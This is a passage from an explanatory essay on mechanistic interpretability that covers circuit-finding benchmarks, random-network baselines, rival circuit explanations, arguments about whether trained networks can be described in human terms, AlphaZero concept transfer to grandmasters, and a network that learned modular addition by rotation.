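For some very small networks, the correct explanation is known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program written by a person into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match the two halves of a transformer layer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and others average values from selected positions, as attention does.

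One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Given "xacx", an MLP marks the x's by writing 1, 0, 0, 1. Attention then averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fractions. Every dimension has a label, so a researcher can compare a method's output with the right answer.

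However, these networks are too tidy for a fair test. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero and that none of their features overlap. They therefore trained 86 new transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of which came from compiled programs, and let training determine the weights.

They did this by swapping values between runs. Suppose the input is "xacx", but the marks come from a run on "aaxa", where they are 0, 0, 1, 0. The written program would then output 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. Training pushes the network to give the same output when the experimenter makes the same swap inside it. It also penalises the network if a swap anywhere outside the intended circuit changes the output. Without that penalty, other parts of the network ended up doing some of the computation.

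The 16 networks in the main test also behave more like ordinarily trained ones than the compiled versions do. Gupta and colleagues used them to compare five ways of finding a circuit. One, ACDC, tries removing connections and keeps those that matter to the output. Another, edge attribution patching, saves time by estimating the effect of every connection at once from gradients, the slopes that training uses to adjust weights. Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

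ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on the benchmark, although an earlier comparison of the two on circuits worked out by hand was inconclusive. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found that their training had made the gradients very small, so the benchmark may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

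Newer methods score well on an extended version of the same benchmark. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognise circuits in other networks, using examples with known answers. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 cases it had not seen. Another method, which they adapted from graph research, needs no such examples and reached 0.950.

These scores are less impressive than they sound, because most connections in a network lie outside any given circuit. If 20 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit and the AUROC is 0.95, then on average 49 of the 980 connections outside the circuit (5%) rank above each one inside it. Even a perfect list of the circuit's connections would show only where the computation happens, and someone would still have to work out what each part does, as with the 186 transistors.

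Even "the true circuit" depends somewhat on how researchers test for it. Gupta and colleagues found that only parts inside the circuit mattered when they replaced a part's activation with its average, but that some outside parts also mattered when they replaced it with zero. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of work, the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of methods.

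A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a large language model. Success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on one, because each benchmark network performs a single small task. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a circuit that is provably the right one for an ordinary transformer.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted what was in the photographs. A scan covers many places, and if each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false positives. The usual analysis left out the standard statistical corrections for this.

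The equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists many kinds of method that have produced plausible explanations of such networks, including some that rely on interventions. It also reports new experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. A probe could predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, even when all the weights of the language model BERT had been randomised.

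This result is easier to explain than the salmon result. A random network still has different vectors for "awful" and "wonderful", and its layers scramble the difference without erasing it, so the probe can learn to tell the words apart even though the network has learned nothing.

Beating chance is therefore the wrong standard, and the paper proposes a stricter one. The researcher randomises the network B times, trains a probe on each version, and counts the number k that do at least as well as the probe on the trained network. The p-value is

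p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments used 100 random networks.

By this standard, none of BERT's layers was significantly better than random ones for judging film reviews, although all of them easily beat guessing. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were significantly better. The test measures only what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

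A third experiment followed up earlier research, which had found that a probe could read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, as if the model contained a map of the world. The experiment kept the trained word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe could still recover about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did significantly better than random ones by the end of the network, but much of the location information was already in the word vectors.

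Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. The list often has tens of thousands of items, too many for people to examine, so researchers have a language model describe each item from passages where it is active. They score each description by how well a language model can use it to tell whether the words marked in a passage are the ones where the item is active.

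Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, descriptions of items from the randomised networks scored about as well as descriptions from the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The descriptions were correct, but an item that is active on a single word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything, so a high score is not a sign of a learned concept. A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. In trained networks, items in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while in randomised networks they were still active on only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite other researchers who found SAEs much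 better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a popular score than against SAEs themselves.

### Several explanations that all pass

A method can pass both checks and still leave more than one possible explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. The water tanks that leaked at the same rate did not meet this requirement. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks do.

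They used networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either.

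Méloux and colleagues first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85. For each part, they counted the ways to label its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping values between runs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places in total, with matches for both algorithms.

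As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had a unique explanation. Choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one either, since several were equally simple.

Rival explanations are unusually easy to find for XOR, because it has only four possible inputs on which a proposed mechanism could fail. Méloux and colleagues found fewer of them when they trained a network on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. This gives some hope for networks that must do many things with limited capacity. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They do not claim that language models have the same problem, only that anyone who thinks it disappears with size should show why.

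*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces one source of the problem to an example that fits on a napkin. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each candidate circuit predicts what the network will do, treating any unit outside the circuit as fixed at zero:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
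|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary inputs, so a preference for small circuits would wrongly rule out the only correct one. Forcing A and then B to 1 leaves only the circuit that contains both. The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but in a large network the backup route may be active only in some contexts, and finding the intervention that exposes it is an open problem.

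The circuits in the table predict different experimental results, which is a problem even if, as some philosophers would say, a unique explanation is too much to ask. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation may be enough if it lets people predict and control the network. The A-only circuit does not meet that standard, because someone who believed in it and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that nothing had changed.

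### Baselines, rivals and stated uncertainty

The first remedy is to compare results with a random baseline, and different baselines test different things. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. Randomising the layers but keeping the word vectors tests whether the trained layers add anything, and a partly trained network can show when a structure appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such comparisons are practical even for large models, because some of the baselines need at most one extra run of the network.

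Baselines don't help with the two-unit network, because every candidate circuit there describes something real. Researchers instead need to name rival explanations and look for an intervention whose result would differ depending on which one is right. They can also say in advance what result would refute their claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this for the claim that a model's explanation of its own answer draws on the cue that led to the answer. In its experiments, several favourable statistics were not enough to support that claim without a further control showing that the effect was specific to the cue.

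When rival explanations remain tied, researchers should report the tie ("either unit is sufficient") rather than favour the one found by whichever program ran first. They should also report when results vary with the random seed, the dataset or the type of ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues against the view that better methods will fix these problems without a turn to statistics, because many of the better methods so far, such as probes with limited capacity, were statistical remedies under another name. The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses worth testing.

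*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) draws on neuroscience's experience to set out the steps from an observation to a claim about mechanism. It reports no new experiments, and most of its warnings are familiar, but it is unusually clear about which evidence supports which conclusion.

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether later stages change as expected.

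An effect on behaviour also does not show what a part does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depend on the region's input. A related difficulty in language models is that later layers can partly make up for a removed attention unit, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part is thought to perform, then deriving what an intervention should change, where, and what it should leave the same. The experiment on the chip's carry wire follows this approach.

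Experiments can also test how parts of a system depend on each other. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can evidently restore the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have established.

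Hu and colleagues also advise checking again whether the explanation was about the right kind of object. They cite studies in which the parts that carried out a task changed during training while the algorithm stayed much the same. Similarly, SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different individual features that still occupy the same larger subspaces. In such a case, a claim about a particular feature may not hold after a second training run of the SAE, even if a claim about the subspace does.

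## The case that trained weights cannot be put into human terms

Better controls and better-chosen interventions help only if a trained network contains something a person could describe. People who doubt this usually give several reasons together: nobody designed the parts, there are billions of them, their combined behaviour cannot be summarised, and whatever they represent is foreign to us. These are separate arguments, and an experiment that counts against one may not bear on the others.

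### Nobody named the parts

Engineers rely heavily on the names and purposes that designers gave to the parts of a system. Trained weights come with neither, which is one argument that they have no meaning to recover.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects that step in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the diagram, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram easy to understand, but the calculations don't use them. The same five nodes and arrows could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the calculations would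 come out the same, but a reader couldn't tell what the diagram described.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting quantities inside a model to things outside it, which a label doesn't do. To show that a node called Q7 tracks a sprinkler, someone has to compare it with the real sprinkler, including on dry days when the sprinkler was off. Otherwise, Q7 might only be recording the absence of rain. They would need the same comparison if the designer had named the node "sprinkler", or if it were a neuron. The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a label that nobody had checked this way.

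Several readers objected in the comments. One thought Wentworth had compared the wrong things, because the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". People chose the nodes in Pearl's diagrams and decided what they meant. The reader argued that a person could build a neural network the same way, by picking a meaning for each neuron and designing weights to suit, and that it would be just as easy to read. Another reader thought it fair to call deep learning less interpretable if it needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for a problem that another method solves with 5, but argued that nobody can read either model if the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion.

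A further comment was that someone who uses a probabilistic model knows from the start which procedure it follows to draw conclusions. Researchers would rightly celebrate if they discovered that a neural network was carrying out the same procedure on some huge internal model. Wentworth partly accepted this, agreeing that there are differences of degree, but maintained that the central problem is the same for both kinds of system.

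A network also differs from Pearl's diagram in that it doesn't come divided into parts. Deleting the diagram's labels leaves five separate nodes that only need names. Wentworth remarks that single neurons are probably the wrong unit for a network, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to divide a network into interpretable parts as one of the field's open problems. Finding the parts may well be harder than naming them, especially if networks mix their concepts together.

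Networks do sometimes develop parts that people recognise. In vision networks, the first layer learns filters for stripes and edges at particular angles, and later layers respond to parts of objects and eventually to faces (Lindsay, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, 2020). AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). These correspondences emerged during training, which makes them more convincing than matches that a random network might also produce.

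Such results refute the claim that only a designer can produce a part with a recognisable meaning. They do not show how much of a network consists of such parts. To find out, researchers would have to label the parts of one network and measure how much of its behaviour on new inputs those parts explain.

### No short description

The description length of something is the number of symbols needed to specify it completely. Suppose a table assigns yes or no to each number from 0 to 1,023. Writing out the answers takes 1,024 bits. If the answer is yes for exactly the even numbers, a rule of perhaps 50 bits can replace the table. If ten numbers break the rule, the description must also list them, at 10 bits each, for a total of about 150 bits.

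Now suppose the answers came from coin tosses. The rule about even numbers would fail about 512 times, so the list of exceptions would take about 5,120 bits, five times as many as the table itself. A cleverer rule is unlikely to help. There are 2^1,024 possible tables but fewer than 2^1,014 descriptions under 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

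Kording, who co-wrote the study of the simulated chip, and the DeepMind researcher Timothy Lillicrap apply this idea to neural networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They write that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that its knowledge of objects ends up in millions of weights. We understand the code, but they say nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network works. They think a meaningful understanding requires a compact description, and they doubt that one exists.

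Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has perhaps 10^1,600 reasonably probable games, and people have long written instruction books about it without reducing good play to a short list of rules. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules of good Go have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, learning the rest would still improve their game.

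Recognising objects could be like Go because it depends on many specific facts about the world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns carry them, and one in a famous song is red. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle. A network that performs well has to store them, so a much shorter version will tend to perform worse. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

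An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, uses astronomy to show what compression can achieve. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted planetary positions well for a thousand years. Newton's theory was barely more accurate, but it explained every orbit, as well as falling apples and the tides, with a single law. Planets happen to obey such a law, but there may not be one for balloons.

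This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole network, but a weaker one against putting the network's contents into human terms, because a long description can still be readable. A telephone directory has no short summary, yet anyone can look up a number in it. Similarly, if a network kept each fact about balloons in an identifiable place, a full account of the network would be enormous, but people could consult the part they needed.

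A short description of a network's weights can fail to explain how the network works. AlphaZero trained on games it played against itself, so the rules of chess, the training program and the initial random numbers would in principle be enough to regenerate all its weights. That description is very short when measured in symbols, but nobody could use it to explain a move without repeating the training and then studying the result.

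Lillicrap and Kording also set a demanding standard for success. They write that a good intermediate language would let people program a strong Go network directly, with no training. Researchers could turn this into an experiment by writing longer and longer explanations of one behaviour, building a program from each, and comparing its performance with the network's. Lillicrap and Kording would be wrong about that behaviour if a program built from a short explanation nearly matched the network, and right if every added page brought another small improvement. Researchers have found compact algorithms for some tiny networks, such as ones that do clock arithmetic.

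### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining how a network learns. The task, the architecture, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights fit into a few equations. People who know them can build variants and predict some of the results. This explains why training produced a particular network, but it does not reduce the complexity of the data.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review progress toward such a theory. They want a "learning mechanics" that, like physics, would predict measurable quantities from first principles. They argue that the main obstacle is complexity, since nothing about the training process is hidden. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions.

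The simplest such network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and leaves out the function f. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so all it can learn is the product a = w₁w₂. Let s be the correct multiplier. If the two weights start out equal and small, and training reduces half the squared error in very small steps, then a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is tiny, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. If a starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 4 at time 1.04 and halfway to a target of 1 at time 3.45. With suitable data and starting weights, a larger network without f behaves like many of these equations side by side, so it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

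Simon and colleagues also look at networks of unlimited width, which fall into one of two regimes depending on the scale of their initial weights. In the "lazy" regime, each weight hardly moves, and the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output while the internal representations stay the same. In the "rich" regime, the representations adapt to the data. Networks of finite width show a similar split, and reducing the scale of their output pushes them towards the rich regime. This matters for interpretability because a lazy network has hardly any learned features to find.

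Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the error as the weights vary. If the error is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so w swings back and forth ever more widely. The boundary is 2/η, here 20. When researchers train real networks on all of their data at once, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists have a quantitative explanation for why it stays there, but not yet for why it climbs in realistic networks.

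The best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the error on new data falls as a power of computation, data and network size. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, and that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error.

Most of this work deliberately concerns aggregates. The boundary at 2/η is the same whether a network is learning the names of people or of towns, so we cannot infer from it what either network has learned. Simon and colleagues hope that their field will become the physics of deep learning while mechanistic interpretability becomes its biology. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, likewise expects the physics of complex systems to help explain how large networks learn. If they are right,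 Lillicrap and Kording's proposal will achieve its aim, but the trained network will still need to be explained.

### No shortcut through the computation

A system can have a very short description and still be impossible to summarise. In a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells changes at each step according to a fixed rule. One such rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. Starting from a single black cell, the number of black cells after n steps is 2 raised to the number of ones in the binary form of n. After 1,023 steps there are 1,024 black cells, and one step later there are two. In this case, the formula gives the count without anyone having to run the automaton.

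Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, believes that many processes have no formula that predicts their outcome, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), he argued that trained networks typically work through irreducible processes.

Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one experiment, each position in a grid could follow either of two rules, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. His program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept any change that did not make the result worse. It reliably succeeded. Different runs reached different solutions, and most of them looked as though they merely happened to work. Using the second rule at a single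 well-chosen position would also have worked, but the random search didn't normally find this simple solution.

After 50,000 changes, a similar search produced a grid that roughly computed a mathematical function from examples. Again, Wolfram could see every step but found no mechanism. He compares machine learning to building a wall from stones that are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there and they fitted. He thinks we can trace what a network does but shouldn't expect a general account of why it works.

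The argument needs three premises: that training selects for what works, whether or not people can understand it; that the computations it finds are mostly irreducible; and that an irreducible computation cannot be explained in human terms. Few people would dispute the first, but the other two are much less secure.

Wolfram qualifies the claim about explanation, writing that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility. Nobody can follow every molecule of a gas, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. Irreducible systems can therefore still follow useful coarse laws, and the smooth error curves seen during training are an example. He doubts whether the regularities in a network will concern anything we care about. A coarse signal might be as regular as a brainwave and reveal as little about the information being processed.

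Lillicrap and Kording also distrust the comparison with a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their history, so averaging over them discards very little. Each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of events years earlier. This objection applies to trained networks too, if each of their parts has learned something different. A useful coarse law would have to average over parts whose differences do not affect the question at hand.

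Irreducibility would prevent us from predicting a system's result faster than the system produces it, but would not by itself prevent us from explaining what the steps are for. A child who understands long addition, for example, knows why each carry is there and still has to work through the digits one at a time.

The argument about shortcuts also applies less naturally to a network than to an automaton. An automaton applies a tiny rule over and over, while a network passes its input once through a limited number of layers with a vast number of weights. For a single pass, the length of the description is the more obvious problem. The argument has more force when a language model writes thousands of tokens and reads each one back in, because its behaviour then depends on a long chain of repeated steps.

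Wolfram's premise about what training finds can be tested. His random search produced a different solution on every run, and it would support him if ordinary training also produced solutions with nothing in common. But Simon and colleagues list representations that recur across different models as one of their main signs that a theory is possible. Networks' tendency to learn simple functions first also fits poorly with the picture of randomly collected stones. Readable algorithms in small networks show that training can find an orderly method, but not how often it does so in large ones.

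### Concepts that are not ours

A network could have clean parts and regular laws, but the parts might correspond to nothing that people have ever thought about. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports this view in its summary of a magazine excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because physicists want to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks tools, perhaps AI-based ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

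Amodei observes that AI's predictions about DNA and proteins already often rest on patterns that people find hard to understand and that give them no biological insight. He believes interpretability research can help with this.

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that are absent from human play and tried to teach them to grandmasters. One of the researchers, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, has turned her interpretability work towards passing a network's knowledge on to people.

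The researchers first checked whether there was likely to be anything new to find. They fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human ones, even though the human positions themselves were slightly more varied. The difference is only 5%, and a direction is not the same thing as a concept, so this is at most weak evidence that there was something new to find.

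AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector v, with few non-zero entries, whose dot product with the network's activations z was higher along the chosen line, or lower if the concept was about avoiding something. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where a weaker and a stronger version of AlphaZero chose different moves.

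About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed the next two checks. First, a concept had to be teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same moves less than 20% of the time trained on some examples of the concept and had to improve on others it had not seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to be new, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games could. Of the remaining candidates, 27.1% failed this check.

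The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the study's earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

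| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47% correct. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness. The surprise was that the advanced pawn later let White give up the queen (worth nine points) for a bishop and a knight (worth six together) and gain a lasting advantage. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four new ones afterwards.

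The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though people at that level do this anyway. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts, so the experiment cannot show whether the players learned the concepts or just looked for stranger moves. The researchers did make such a comparison when they taught a network, which learned more from the selected positions than from random ones.

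Nobody can say exactly what the players learned, because the method produces no verbal description. Schut and colleagues offer their own rough summaries, but admit that it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common. The players' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas, but they may have acquired a skill they could not fully describe. Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unsatisfied with methods they could not explain to their colleagues.

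Even so, the study weakens the claim that a machine's concepts must stay inaccessible to people. People have always learned new concepts, and these players seem to have begun learning some after seeing a handful of examples. In a more demanding experiment, a grandmaster who had learned a concept would teach it to another grandmaster without AlphaZero's help. If the second grandmaster improved more than one who had studied unrelated AlphaZero games, the concept would have been put into human terms in a fairly strong sense.

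### Whether to start from the bottom

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) combines several of these arguments into advice about research. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott describe neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce behaviour that none of them has alone. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should likewise begin with a network's large-scale properties and spend much less on reconstructing its mechanisms.

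They add a version of the argument about length. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they reason, the model could have been far smaller. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, judging the returns from a decade of work to be "roughly nonexistent". They cite saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision but barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. They also cite a months-long study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Researchers found parts that seemed to perform a task, but those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind had recently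 given lower priority to sparse autoencoders after one did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Part of the reply is that mechanisms exist at many levels. Physiologists explain a heartbeat in terms of valves, muscle and electrical signals, not subatomic particles. Features and circuits are meant to be intermediate parts of this kind, and most work on them does not try to explain a behaviour one neuron at a time. The analogy with weather is an argument against starting from molecules, but it doesn't show that a network has no such intermediate parts.

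An explanation does not have to cover a whole model. The engineer in the tracing example explained one slow request without describing the rest of the company's software. It is also doubtful that a short explanation implies a smaller model, because an explanation can help a person without being able to perform the model's task. People do sometimes find much smaller models. Lillicrap and Kording cite a vision network that matched a famous predecessor with a fiftieth of its weights, though it was no easier to read.

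The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and it applies equally to representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. But a single pattern for honesty is also a summary, and may fail on the unusual inputs where people most need it.

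The saliency maps failed a check that every method ought to face, but their failure is little evidence against methods that pass it. The Chinchilla result is better evidence for the critics, because it suggests that even a careful investigation of a large model may find only part of a mechanism. A fair comparison would test both approaches on the same model and practical problem, and score them on rare cases that neither side had seen in advance.

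## Small networks whose algorithm has been read

Finding an algorithm that a person can read in even one very small network would show that trained weights can hold one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) searched thoroughly for such an algorithm in a very small network that adds numbers modulo 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, and totals above 112 start again from zero, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

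Their transformer had one layer, with 512 neurons, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and four attention heads. Every number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

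### Adding by rotation

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c the score

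cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or another multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to wrap the sum around at 113, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

The method is easy to follow by hand with modulus 7. Take 5 + 4, which is 9 and wraps round to 2. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Putting these into the first two identities gives −0.22 and 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The last formula then scores every candidate:

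| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its lead over the next-best answer is only 0.38. Adding a second frequency widens the lead to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more with modulus 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

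The identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. A weighted sum can't do this, but attention can, because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input. In two of the four heads, the attention to each number rose and fell as a wave of a single frequency. The other two heads mostly strengthened the signals.

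### Why the explanation is convincing

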